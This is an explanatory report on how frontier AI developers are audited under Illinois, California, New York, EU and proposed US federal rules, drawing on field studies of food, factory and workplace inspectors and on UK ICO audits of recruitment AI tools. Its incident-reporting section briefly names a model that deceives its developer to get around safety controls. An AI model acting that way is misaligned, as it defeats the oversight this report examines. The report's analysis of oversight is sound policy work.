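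SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of state-approved auditors, called independent verification organisations. A company that hires one gets a modest legal benefit. If someone sues over harm from the company's model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Lawyers do not yet know how much weight courts will give the audit.

On September 18, Newsom ordered the state to implement both laws faster. Mondaq gives two deadlines for opening the register of auditors, May 1 and December 1, 2027. The order also called for recommendations by November 16, 2026, on stronger measures, including two that would go well beyond the present laws: stationing verifiers inside frontier companies and independently checking the companies' frameworks and risk assessments.

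Other states and other parts of the industry are also moving toward audits. Virginia has directed a legislative commission to recommend how to license AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. California's SB 1119 requires child-safety audits of companies that run companion chatbots, as Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports. These audits address a specific danger to one group of users, whereas the frontier laws address catastrophes.

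### The European Commission can examine a model itself

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, and the European Commission has had power to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The strictest duties apply to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. The Act requires no yearly audit, but Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through its programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.

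The AI Office can evaluate a model under Article 92 when the documents don't show whether a company complies, or when it is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can then ask the company to comply, to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, about a hundred times the highest penalty for a single violation in Illinois. The Act does not require the Commission to publish its evaluations, so outsiders may learn less from them than from a redacted Illinois report.

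Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU Act with the California and New York laws as rules under which developers assess and disclose their own risks. That description fits the regular paperwork but leaves out the Commission's power to inspect a model directly, which none of the American laws gives a regulator. It is unclear how often the Commission will use this power.

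### A federal bill and a White House accord

The FRONTIER Act would bring yearly audits to the whole United States. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in mid-September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. The bill would bring the frontier safety rules of California, New York and Illinois under federal law, according to Trahan's office.

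The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold as Illinois, 10^26 operations. According to a summary by the bill tracker BillTrack50, independent auditors would check each year whether large developers comply with their own frameworks. Licensed verification organisations would also continually assess whether the very largest developers' frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day. A month-long violation could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive has endorsed the outside reviews.

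The White House accord of September 29, 2026, is a one-page commitment that President Trump signed with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers. Each company is to run internal controls, have an internal team check them, "partner with" an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The wording on outside assessment sets no frequency. The National Law Review notes that the accord names no federal agency to supervise the companies, imposes no penalties and does not require anyone to publish the audit reports.

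Desai (2026) criticises the accord in *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune opinion piece, for not defining who is qualified to do the assessments or what independence means. Two companies could then meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's controls and later assesses them. California's AB 1405 bars auditors from evaluating their own work, but the accord has no such rule.

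Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance services, as Fortune states at the top of the piece. The minimum qualifications and independent quality reviews she recommends would probably bring business to established firms like hers. However, the National Law Review lists the same omissions, so her description of the gap does not depend on her word. It also points out that an evaluator hired and paid by the company differs from one appointed by a government agency. Desai's proposed standards for assessors would not remove that difference.

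### The company's own promise as the standard

Suppose Northmere is large enough for the Illinois law to apply, and it promises in its framework that staff will review high-priority alerts within 24 hours. A rival promises in its own framework to review them "in a timely manner". If both take three days, Northmere has broken its framework and may owe a penalty, while the rival can argue that it has complied with its own. If Northmere then changes its limit to three days, it only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

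In Homewood and colleagues' terms, the Illinois audit is a compliance review, not an adequacy review. Section 10 lists the topics a framework must address but sets no minimum level of safety for any of them. The auditor's recommendations also cover only how to comply better, not whether to promise more. This gives the company a legal incentive to promise as little as it reasonably can.

The law does put some pressure on companies to avoid empty frameworks by making them embarrassing, but it does not make them unlawful. Customers, journalists and rivals can read the published frameworks and compare them. The law also bars a company from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made reasonably and in good faith.

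The accord has a similar weakness. Its outside auditors are to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. This tests operating effectiveness rather than design, so a badly designed filter could pass. In the EU, the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice also write their own frameworks, but in principle a weak framework does not excuse them from that legal duty.

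SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards, since they hold much of the expertise, but makes them disclose the evidence. This approach responds to a dilemma described by Ziosi and colleagues, in which acting too early can entrench ineffective rules and acting too late can leave society exposed. The National Law Review argues that detailed technical rules could soon become obsolete, while a duty to have effective controls and independent tests may last longer. "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work," says Andrew Freedman, chief executive of the advocacy group Fathom (2026).

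This is a good argument against writing a filter's blocking rate into a statute, but it doesn't mean each company should set its own standard. A law can specify the required result and leave the method open, as the FRONTIER Act would for the largest developers. Their verifiers would apply one public standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and could change their tests as the technology changed.

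Adequacy is harder to judge than compliance. Competent verifiers may disagree about it, and a company that can choose its verifier has a reason to pick a lenient one. Fathom, which has long promoted this model, answers that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proves inadequate in practice, but by then the harm may already have happened. Fathom itself wants the bill to give the government more ways to make companies fix known gaps early, not only when a catastrophe is imminent.

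### Incident reports and employees who report faults

Illinois requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. New York also allows 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, or 24 hours when someone is in imminent danger. The EU Act requires reports of serious incidents without undue delay, and its code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The FRONTIER Act would send reports to a federal under secretary. None of the accord's four layers includes a report to the government.

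The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. Illinois law counts stolen weights or a loss of control as an incident only if someone is injured or killed. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Leaving a filter off for 14 days would normally not qualify unless serious harm followed, even if dangerous instructions got through. An inspector would most like to know about near misses like this, because they reveal a weak control before anyone gets hurt.

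The Illinois audit also leaves incident reporting largely unchecked. The auditor examines compliance with Section 10, but the duty to report incidents is in Section 15. A company's framework has to describe how it identifies and responds to incidents, so an auditor can check that process. The act does not require the auditor to check whether the company reported every incident to the state on time, which is part of item 9 on Northmere's form.

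Employees may be able to fill that gap. Illinois prohibits retaliation against "covered employees" who report a violation or a specific and substantial danger. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with directors every quarter. Someone in sales who knew about a disabled filter would probably not be a covered employee, but the state's general whistleblower law also protects other staff who report violations.

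California protects much the same group of safety staff. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's governor signed in December 2025 had no whistleblower section, so employees had to rely on the state's general labour law. In the EU, the whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The accord's four layers include no whistleblower protections for employees.

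### Which kinds of audit the texts provide for

Illinois provides for routine audits, and the FRONTIER Act would do so nationally. The accord provides for something close to a routine audit but sets no interval. None of these texts requires an auditor to come back and check a particular correction. In Illinois, the next year's auditor may look at the previous year's deviations, but a new auditor doesn't have to start from the old report. The accord makes the internal team and the board committee responsible for corrections, so the company confirms its own repairs. The FDA generally sends its investigators back before it lifts a plant's worst classification.

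The American laws do not provide for audits triggered by complaints either. Illinois officials must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public, but the act does not let them send in an auditor in response. A complaint can lead to a lawsuit by the attorney general, and outside groups have already complained under SB 53. Enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring software, also depends heavily on complaints.

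The EU Act comes closest to a complaint audit. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can lodge a complaint against its provider, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a risk. Either may lead to a demand for documents and then to an evaluation of the model. Ordinary users have no formal right to complain about a model's provider, but they can write to the AI Office.

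| Text | Status | Routine audit | Follow-up audit | Complaint audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; audits from 2028 | Yearly, by an auditor the company hires | None required; the next yearly audit may recheck | None; officials may review reports from the public |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None | None | None; the attorney general can sue |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 2026; auditors must register by 2029 | None required; rules for audits that do take place | None required; reports must include corrective measures | None of developers; the state can investigate auditors |
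| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | None | None | None; the attorney general can sue |
| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce since August 2026 | None on a fixed schedule | No set visit; the Commission can request corrections and further documents | Possible after a complaint or an expert alert |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, in House committee in September 2026 | Yearly; continuing assessment of the largest developers | Continuing assessment could include it | Incident reports go to federal officials |
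| White House accord | Signed September 2026; voluntary | Outside assessment at no stated interval | None by the auditor; a board committee oversees corrections | None |

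## Field studies of inspectors in other industries

It is too early to measure how well inspectors perform at AI developers. Illinois's yearly audits start in 2028, and a long series of comparable inspections will take years after that. Restaurants and factories have had inspectors for decades, and some agencies keep records of hundreds of thousands of visits. Researchers can compare what inspectors find before and after an agency changes its forms, equipment or staffing, and in a few places they have run experiments.

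The arithmetic for Northmere's form assumes that an inspector recognises every fault in the sample, or at least 70% of them. Food inspectors can fall far short of that. *Do Checklists Make a Difference?* (Ho, Sherman and Wyman, 2018) reports that inspectors in King County, which includes Seattle, cited restaurants for hand-washing violations in 3% of inspections, while FDA inspectors saw such violations in 76% of their own visits. The FDA's visits were separate and may have been longer or stricter, but those differences are unlikely to explain a 25-fold gap.

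### A checklist in King County

Much of the enthusiasm for checklists comes from surgery. In a well-known study of eight hospitals, the complication rate fell from 11% to 7% after surgical teams began using a checklist. But the organisers had picked those hospitals from dozens of applicants, and staff also got training, data on their own failures and visits from the researchers. Any of these could have caused the improvement.

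King County's health department unintentionally created a cleaner test in 2005 when it changed its inspection score sheet. The department had nearly 40 inspectors for about 10,000 establishments, and a typical full-service restaurant was supposed to get three unannounced visits a year. The old sheet listed about 50 rules, but inspectors only had to record the violations they noticed. The new sheet required them to mark each "critical" item, such as the cooling of cooked food, as in or out of compliance. For "noncritical" items, such as lighting and garbage disposal, they still only had to record the violations they noticed.

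The department rewrote many of its rules at the same time, which would normally spoil the comparison. Ho and colleagues therefore reviewed the old and new codes with county staff and kept only the 15 violations that meant the same thing in both. Inspectors had received no training on these items or on how to use the checklist. The data cover 95,087 inspections between 2001 and 2009 by 37 inspectors who worked under both forms.

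The researchers used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. If restaurants had become cleaner, or inspectors laxer, citations should have fallen in both groups. Only an additional change in citations for critical items would suggest that the checklist had an effect.

| Violations with the same meaning throughout | Share of inspections citing the average item, before | After |
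|---|---|---|
| Critical, moved to the checklist | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Noncritical, not on the checklist | 4.4% | 4.2% |
| Staff food-safety training, relabelled critical | 7.5% | 11.0% |

Citations of critical items fell by 0.1 percentage points and citations of noncritical items by 0.2, a raw difference of 0.1 points in favour of the checklist. After adjusting for differences between inspectors and between restaurants, Ho and colleagues detected no effect.

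The checklist clearly didn't transform these inspections, but it could have had a modest effect that the study was unable to detect. The main regression estimate is −0.01 on a log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.07, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% fewer citations to about 14% more. The researchers consider the estimate precise enough to rule out a substantial gain. That is true in percentage points, but inspectors rarely cited these items to begin with, so a small change in points can be a sizeable relative change.

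Ho and colleagues also found no sign that the form made inspectors more alike. They tested whether it prompted lenient inspectors to cite more and severe ones to cite less, which could have happened without changing the average. This result weakens the argument that standard forms make inspections fairer, at least where inspectors must interpret the items. Ho had earlier documented inspectors in the county citing different violations for the same conduct.

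The hand-washing figures make it unlikely that inspectors were already citing these items as often as they should. Their experience better explains the result. In 2017, the median employee of the county's food programme had been in the job for 15 years, and people who have done the same inspection thousands of times may not need a reminder. A form could still help newcomers, and auditors of AI developers will all be new to the work for a while.

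By contrast, citations rose by nearly half for the relabelled item, which required restaurants to show that every employee held a current food-safety card. The requirement had not changed, but the new form classed it as critical and moved it from near the end of the sheet to second place. Ho and colleagues attribute the rise to the item's new prominence, because other critical items also got tick boxes and showed no increase. But this evidence comes from a single item whose label, position and format all changed at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

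More citations did not necessarily mean safer food. The evidence that training every employee improves hygiene is mixed, and none of the six other large metropolitan areas that require it treats the rule as critical. Ho and colleagues suspect that the change made inspectors use their time less well. The severity column on Northmere's form could have the same effect. It may influence what inspectors focus on more than the questions do, so an item with the wrong severity grade could do more harm than a badly worded one.

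Evidence from other fields is thin. Ho and colleagues found 79 earlier studies of whether checklists improve outcomes, 68 of them in health care. They found no published measurement of the effect of checklists in aviation, despite their reputation there. In software, the field closest to AI, the randomised trials reported 11 main results. None showed a statistically significant improvement. Two were significantly negative, five were inconclusive, and four lacked enough information to classify.

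### A longer list in Florida

Before Florida gave its restaurant inspectors handheld computers, mostly in early 2004, they used a two-page paper checklist with 55 broad categories. The handhelds listed about 1,000 specific violations under those categories, with an explanation of each, and could display the restaurant's earlier reports.

The benefit of such a device is difficult to measure because the number of violations on a report depends on both the restaurant and the inspector. If both improve, the count may barely change. Suppose a kitchen has 20 violations and the inspector finds half of them, so the report lists 10. If a better method finds 60%, and the owner responds by cutting the violations to 15, the next report lists 9.

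Jin and Lee (2013), in *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance*, separated the two effects by looking at the first visit in which the inspector used a device instead of a paper form. If a kitchen has *v* violations and the inspector detects a share *e* of them, the report lists *v* × *e*. The owner prepared for an inspector with a paper form, so *v* should be about the same as on the last paper visit. Any increase in the count must then come from *e*.

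Inspectors reported 11.3% more violations on that first visit. The estimate comes from 290,179 inspections of 51,192 restaurants and compares visits by the same inspector to the same restaurant. If owners had heard about the devices and cleaned up in advance, the true gain in detection was larger. In the first months the devices were in use, the estimate was closer to 20%.

After that, the count fell by about 5% for each earlier device visit to the restaurant. Jin and Lee treat this as an upper limit on how much restaurants improved, since inspectors may also have eased off once they expected cleaner kitchens. Moving from no devices to full use was also associated with a drop of 1.2 percentage points in the chance that a county had a restaurant-related outbreak of foodborne illness in a given 15-day period, from an average of 4.5%. That would be a large benefit, but the result is significant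 only at the 90% level, so it is weaker evidence than the inspection data.

### Why both results can be right

King County required its inspectors to tick boxes for rules they knew well, whereas Florida gave its inspectors about a thousand details that nobody could be expected to remember. Jin and Lee's breakdown by category supports this explanation. The device significantly increased detection only in categories with at least ten specific violations, and the gain was largest in those with 20 or more. The paper form had left little out of the shorter categories.

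Besides listing violations, the device provided explanations, which may have settled doubts about borderline cases, and earlier reports, which showed where a restaurant had failed before. Part of the increase could also come from how inspectors recorded faults. An inspector who sees separate entries for two related faults may log both, but might make only one mark on a paper form with a single broad category. This effect, too, would appear mainly in the long categories. The fall in outbreaks is some evidence that the extra findings were real.

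The two estimates are also statistically compatible, because an 11% increase lies within the range consistent with the King County data. Together, the studies suggest that Northmere's inspector would gain little from being asked on a form whether the agent stays within its permissions. A prompt that lists each type of tool, file store and network route the agent might use is more likely to remind the inspector of something an expert would forget. It would take longer to complete, and the devices in Florida seem to have slowed inspectors down during the first year.

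### New inspectors find more

*A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) examined 426,831 Florida restaurant inspections by 358 inspectors. Inspectors visiting a restaurant for the first time reported 9.36 violations on average, 27% more than the 7.38 reported by inspectors who had been there before. The count jumped when a new inspector arrived, dropped sharply on that inspector's second visit and then declined slowly until another inspector took over.

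Some of the gap reflects differences between restaurants, trends over time and the strictness of individual inspectors. After adjusting for these, Jin and Lee estimate that a new inspector reports 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector would on a second visit. The increase is largest for critical violations, at 17.5%.

Jin and Lee think it unlikely that friendships or bribes between inspectors and owners explain the gap in Florida. Only 1.6% of regular inspections led to a fine, a separate branch of the agency set the amount, and the average was $861, so an owner had little to gain from a bribe. Jin and Lee also checked whether the agency sent new inspectors to the dirtiest restaurants. New assignments mostly followed from retirements, new hires and where inspectors lived, and the gap remained when they used only changes caused by staff turnover.

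That leaves two main explanations. An inspector has to look everywhere on a first visit, but may go straight to the places that failed before on a second. Restaurants may also learn what their inspector cares about and concentrate on that. If the inspector is strict about bathrooms and relaxed about food temperature, the bathrooms will be clean but the refrigerator will be too warm when a different inspector arrives.

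The second explanation applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask argument to restaurants, but the direct evidence for it is weak. If restaurants tailor their efforts to one inspector, a successor who is stricter on some category should find extra violations in it. Jin and Lee found this only for critical violations, and the effect was small, with a successor 65% stricter than the last inspector finding 1.9% more than expected. There was no effect for the violations most closely linked to illness, and the effect was reversed for noncritical ones. Declining attention seems to explain much more of the pattern.

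Jin and Lee then simulated two reforms. Assigning inspectors at random within each district would make over 80% of visits first visits, up from 27%, and raise the number of detected violations by 11–18%, depending on the type. Training every inspector to match the strictest one would produce an increase 12 to 17 times as large. The second estimate deserves caution because it assumes that training can make the whole workforce like one extreme individual, and that every extra citation is a real violation. Jin and Lee defend the latter assumption by noting that restaurants can contest a report, but with so few fines, many owners may not have bothered to do so.

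These results could support changing a developer's auditors every year, but a new auditor would have more to learn than a new restaurant inspector. An inspector can see most of a kitchen in an hour or two, while an auditor may need weeks to learn how a developer's filters, logs and customer settings work together. A new auditor would spend much of the first visit on this and could miss faults that a returning one would spot. Pairing a returning auditor with a new one would preserve some knowledge and still bring in someone who has to look everywhere.

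### The order and timing of visits

The violations an inspector records at one site also depend on the site visited before it. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, by Maria Ibáñez and Michael Toffel, analyses thousands of food-safety inspections and finds that inspectors cite more violations after visiting an establishment whose compliance is worse or has been getting worse. According to their online supplement, inspectors visited more than one site on about two-thirds of their working days, so one visit could often influence the next.

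Fatigue also reduces the number of violations inspectors report. In the Florida data, Jin and Lee found that inspectors reported about 0.24 fewer violations for each inspection they had already done that day, or about 3% of the average. On this estimate, a restaurant inspected fourth has about 9% fewer reported violations than if it had been inspected first. Inspectors choose their own order, so some may have visited problem restaurants first, but this explanation is less likely because the comparison is between visits to the same restaurant.

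Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors' schedules could end many violations* (2018) reports an estimate from Ibáñez and Toffel's research that better schedules could uncover hundreds of thousands of overlooked violations a year across the United States and prevent 19 million illnesses and nearly 51,000 hospitalisations. The effect on citations is much better supported than the effect on illness, which depends on restaurants correcting the extra violations and on those violations being ones that make people ill. Ho and colleagues give reasons to doubt the second assumption. For instance, the FDA lists menu warnings about raw food among its important interventions, but none of the references it cites supports the idea that these warnings improve public health.

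Fatigue is another reason for AI auditors to have software check timestamps, but human judgment is harder to protect. An auditor may judge a case more harshly after reading 50 badly handled abuse cases, or skim it after reading 50 good ones. Shuffling the cases and having a second person grade some of them independently would at least reveal the problem.

The timing of an inspection also affects how a company behaves. In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025) studied inspections of patient care, where providers' effort fluctuates and patient survival rises and falls with it. They estimate that making inspections unpredictable could increase effort as much as making them 12% more frequent, while losing very little of the information that inspections provide.

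For a site inspected once a year, 12% amounts to one extra inspection about every eight years. This is a modest gain, though it should cost far less than an extra inspection. The gain could be larger at an AI developer, because a care provider has to find and schedule staff before a visit, while an engineer can restore a filter setting in minutes. But a surprise visit is less useful if the auditor has to wait a week for access to the logs.

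### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Restaurant inspectors are public employees on fixed salaries. When the inspected company chooses and pays its own auditors, they can be tempted to report what it wants to hear. The best evidence of how this affects audits comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where factories hired private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year field experiment there, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

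Under the existing system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. A cluster of readings just under a limit is a warning sign, since real measurements would normally fall on both sides of it. The paperwork from a single audit would not have revealed this, because each report showed a passing reading.

For some of the factories, the experiment changed how auditors were paid, assigned auditors at random, and introduced back-checks, in which someone else repeats the measurement. Auditors working under the new rules reported more truthfully, and the share of factories falsely reported as compliant fell substantially. The factories then cut their emissions. This last result matters most because regulators want accurate reports as a means to cleaner air.

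The paper concludes that better incentives for auditors can make regulation more effective. The experiment is strong evidence for this when the changes are adopted as a package, but weaker evidence for each change, because they were introduced together. Random assignment gives auditors less reason to please a client, and back-checks make it risky for them to report a false reading. A regulator who adopted only one of the measures could not count on the full benefit.

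Developers in Illinois will still choose their own auditors, as firms did under the old Gujarat arrangement. Back-checks would be easy to add for some of Northmere's items. A second tester could send the same requests to the filter and compare the blocking rates, or draw a new sample of alerts from the same log. A conclusion such as "substantially complied" is harder to back-check, because two honest auditors may reasonably disagree. The regulator would have to require auditors to report measurements alongside their opinions before anyone could catch a false opinion.

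### Random visits, targeted visits and complaints

An inspectorate with too few staff to visit every site has to choose which ones to inspect. Suppose 10 of 100 sites have a serious fault and inspectors can visit 20. If they choose at random, they will find two of the faulty sites on average. If they visit the 20 that look most suspicious from past records or other warning signs, and six of the faulty sites are among them, they will find six. But if they only visit suspicious sites, they will not find the other four or learn that their warning signs are out of date.

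Random visits also help show whether inspections work. If inspectors choose workplaces that have just had a bad year for accidents, many will improve the following year anyway, and the improvement will seem to come from the inspections. Inspections will seem useless if inspectors choose places that are always dangerous, because those sites may look worse than the rest even after being inspected.

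California's workplace safety inspections included a random element that avoids both problems. As Jin and Lee note, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) used it to examine how inspections affected injuries and other outcomes. Their article in *Science* is titled *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. The result is good evidence that inspections can prevent harm without obvious job losses, but it does not show that random visits prevent more harm than well-targeted ones would.

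Complaints are another way to choose sites. In the Florida data, about 4% of regular inspections began with a complaint. Jin and Lee's estimates imply that, after allowing for the restaurant and the inspector, inspectors reported about 1.5 fewer violations on those visits than on others, a difference of nearly a fifth of the average. Jin and Lee don't explain the difference. Inspectors may have looked into the complaint and left without going through the rest of the form, or many of the complaints may have been unfounded.

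A complaint visit that finds few violations can still be useful, since one confirmed case of spoiled meat may matter more than eight minor violations. But the low count shows that complaint visits are a poor substitute for routine ones. If a regulator investigates a complaint about Northmere's account suspensions and finds little, it has learned almost nothing about the agent's permissions, so it should not treat the result as a reason to postpone the next routine audit.

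Only a few companies develop the most capable AI models, so an inspectorate could visit all of them. Within each company, it would still have to decide whether to pick customers, dates, accounts and systems at random or target them. Auditors could choose most of the sample using warning signs, such as a customer's request for fewer restrictions, and draw the rest at random to find problems the warning signs miss.

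### From kitchens to AI developers

The findings about how inspectors behave are the most likely to apply to AI audits. Auditors of AI systems will get tired, pay less attention to what they have already checked and focus on the items marked critical on the form. Those hired by the company they audit will want to be hired again. There is little reason to think technical expertise removes any of these tendencies, though they could be much stronger or weaker than researchers measured in restaurants.

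The findings about forms are harder to apply to AI, because restaurant hazards are well known and change little. An inspector can see a dirty surface or take a refrigerator's temperature, and the form already has a line for the violation. All the measurements from King County and Florida concern faults of this kind. They do not show how often an inspector notices a hazard that nobody has listed, which is the more worrying case with AI agents.

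Even in food safety, rule changes make inspection results hard to compare over time. After King County revised its code once, fewer than a quarter of the violations were equivalent to those in the old code. An inspectorate that updated its AI form every year to keep up with new products would soon have very few items it could compare.

AI systems change even faster than the rules. Florida's restaurants went about six months between regular inspections, and most kitchens would have had the same layout, equipment and menu on both visits. At the pace of releases that Gomez and colleagues report, an AI developer would release one or two major models in that time, so a returning auditor's knowledge of where the problems were would go out of date sooner than a restaurant inspector's.

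Researchers studying the older industries could also compare outcomes that are common enough to count, such as injuries, emissions and outbreaks of illness. The catastrophes that the frontier AI laws address are too rare for anyone to wait for enough of them to judge an audit method. An inspectorate could instead plant faults and see how many the auditors find. With Northmere's agreement, it might switch off the filter on a dummy customer account or insert 20 mishandled alerts into a copy of the log.

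Ho and colleagues suggest a design that would work even in a single jurisdiction. The agency starts with a checklist containing a randomly chosen half of the items and adds the rest later, so that it can compare each inspector's work under the two formats. Illinois could do this from its first audits, but a few audits a year would produce far too little data by themselves, since even 95,087 inspections in King County left a margin of about 14% either way. Adding planted faults could produce a useful comparison much sooner, because each auditor could search dozens of test logs in a week and the organisers would know the right answer for each one.

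## What published audits of AI developers found

Illinois's auditors will not start work until 2028, but a few public bodies have already audited AI systems against a fixed list of topics and published the results. One of the fullest records is *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK. It describes audits that ICO staff carried out between August 2023 and May 2024 at companies that make AI tools for recruiters.

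These tools are simpler than Northmere's assistant and agent. Some search profile databases for people who fit a vacancy, some score CVs, and some predict a candidate's personality from a video interview. The ICO excluded generative AI, such as chatbots, and tools that process biometric data from its audits. They therefore contain no evidence about chatbot filters or agent permissions, and they concern privacy and discrimination, not catastrophes. But they show what inspectors tend to find when they ask several AI developers about the same subjects.

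### Ten areas at every company

The auditors covered the same ten areas in every audit to identify common themes. They read policies, interviewed privacy and technical staff, and reviewed design documents, system specifications and management information. The ICO's list of its main methods does not include running the tools on test applications, so an auditor could learn how a company had measured bias but would have had to take the measurements largely on trust.

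The findings use some terms from data protection law. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, while a processor handles the data on a controller's instructions. In an impact assessment, an organisation works out the risks to people, and how to reduce them, before it starts a risky use of their data.

| Area | What most companies had | Faults at some companies |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy management | Senior oversight, a responsible manager, written policies | Wrong or undefined role as controller or processor; no legal basis for some uses of data |
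| Impact assessments and risk | An assessment completed before launch | Thin, undated or out-of-date assessments; some written just before the audit |
| Data minimisation and purpose | A view of the minimum data the tool needs | Reuse of candidates' data without showing that the new purpose was compatible; indefinite storage |
| Training and testing | Separate training and test data | Unrepresentative data; known risks of bias left alone |
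| Accuracy and bias | Repeated tests, including before updates | Guesses at gender and ethnicity, too unreliable for monitoring bias |
| Transparency | A published privacy policy | Little or no mention of AI in the policy |
| Privacy trade-offs | A record of the main design choices | No record, or practice that differed from the record |
| Human review | Some human check on the outputs | Untrained reviewers, inconsistent checks |
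| Security | Encryption, access limits, monitoring, backups | Access logs that nobody meaningfully reviewed |
| Third parties | Written contracts | Vague instructions; new subcontractors without written permission |

The auditors made 296 recommendations and added 42 advisory notes. The companies accepted 97% of the recommendations in full and 3% in part, and rejected none. The most recommendations concerned the privacy management framework, closely followed by impact assessments and risk management, according to the law firm Doyle Clayton's *Recruiting the right AI* (2024).

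The published totals do not separate serious faults from minor ones, so this ranking does not establish that paperwork was the companies' worst problem. Documents made up much of the evidence, and a missing section is easy to point out. A thin impact assessment could lead to several recommendations, while an unlawful database of millions of people might lead to only one or two. The ICO (2024) referred only to "several" companies when it announced the results, so readers cannot tell whether a typical company received ten recommendations or fifty.

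### Three faults that a loose question would miss

One company had built a large database of potential candidates from networking sites and data vendors. Its privacy notice said that it kept each profile for a year, but it restarted the year whenever it updated a profile, so in practice it kept most of the database indefinitely. If the auditors had asked only whether there was a retention period, the company would have passed. They also needed to know what started the period, which is the detail that matters for Northmere's alerts too.

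In another case, a company had not tested its candidate search tool for bias internally, and the outside organisation it used had tested it only on artificial data. The company also guessed people's gender and ethnicity from their names and profiles, and let recruiters use those guesses to include or exclude people from search results. The ICO thought this was unlikely to be fair or to have a proper legal basis. An auditor who asked whether a third party had tested the tool for bias would have received a truthful yes, even though such a test need not cover the feature that caused the problem.

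In the third case, a company that scored written interview answers referred candidates to the recruiters' privacy policies for details of how the company used their data, and those policies referred candidates back to the company's. The contracts did not make clear who had to inform candidates, so nobody did so properly. Item-by-item checks tend to miss this type of fault because each policy exists and the problem shows only when the policies are compared. The ICO's auditors could find it because both sets of policies were written down and within the audit's scope.

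Published audits also found a fault similar to one on Northmere's form. Some companies automatically logged whenever staff viewed, edited or deleted personal data, but nobody meaningfully reviewed the logs. An inspector who checked only that logging was switched on would have passed these companies.

The ICO's auditors took account of how a company's customers used its tool, rather than applying a fixed pass mark. One company had launched its tool without a planned accuracy test because it considered the tool "at least better than random". The ICO noted that the tool gave only indicative grades in very limited areas, and that recruiters could correct them. It added that the same standard would usually be too low for a tool that made decisions without human intervention. This approach is sensible, but the audit result then depends on what recruiters actually do with the grades, and the ICO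 was auditing the companies that supplied the tools.

### How much the follow-up confirmed

After the audits, the ICO returned to certain companies that still had significant risks or breaches and reviewed their progress and supporting evidence. In its report, it confirmed that they "had undertaken work towards implementing the recommendations". In its press release of November 6, 2024, the ICO went further, saying it had followed up with the organisations and confirmed that they had implemented the recommended actions. The same release quotes one audited company as saying it was still "actively working to implement" them.

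The report's wording is safer to rely on. It supports the conclusion that the companies with the worst outstanding problems had begun to fix them by the follow-up, but not that they had finished. It also does not establish that their tools had become fairer, since the ICO published no before-and-after measurements of bias.

The companies had agreed to the audits, which affects the results in at least two ways. A developer with something to hide could have declined, so the industry as a whole may be worse than the findings suggest. But companies that agreed may have been more candid with the auditors than companies under investigation would be. Those that gave feedback scored the audits 9.7 out of 10 for improving their understanding of privacy risks and 9.0 for helping them reduce those risks. The scores could be high because the auditors were helpful, lenient or both.

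Like the FDA, the ICO describes its findings as a "snapshot in time", and it notes that companies may have made improvements since.

### Employers and the makers of large models

The ICO's next published work on recruitment, *Recruitment rewired* (March 31, 2026), looked at the employers who use these tools. More than 30 employers spoke to the regulator voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO describes this as engagement, "not an audit or investigation".

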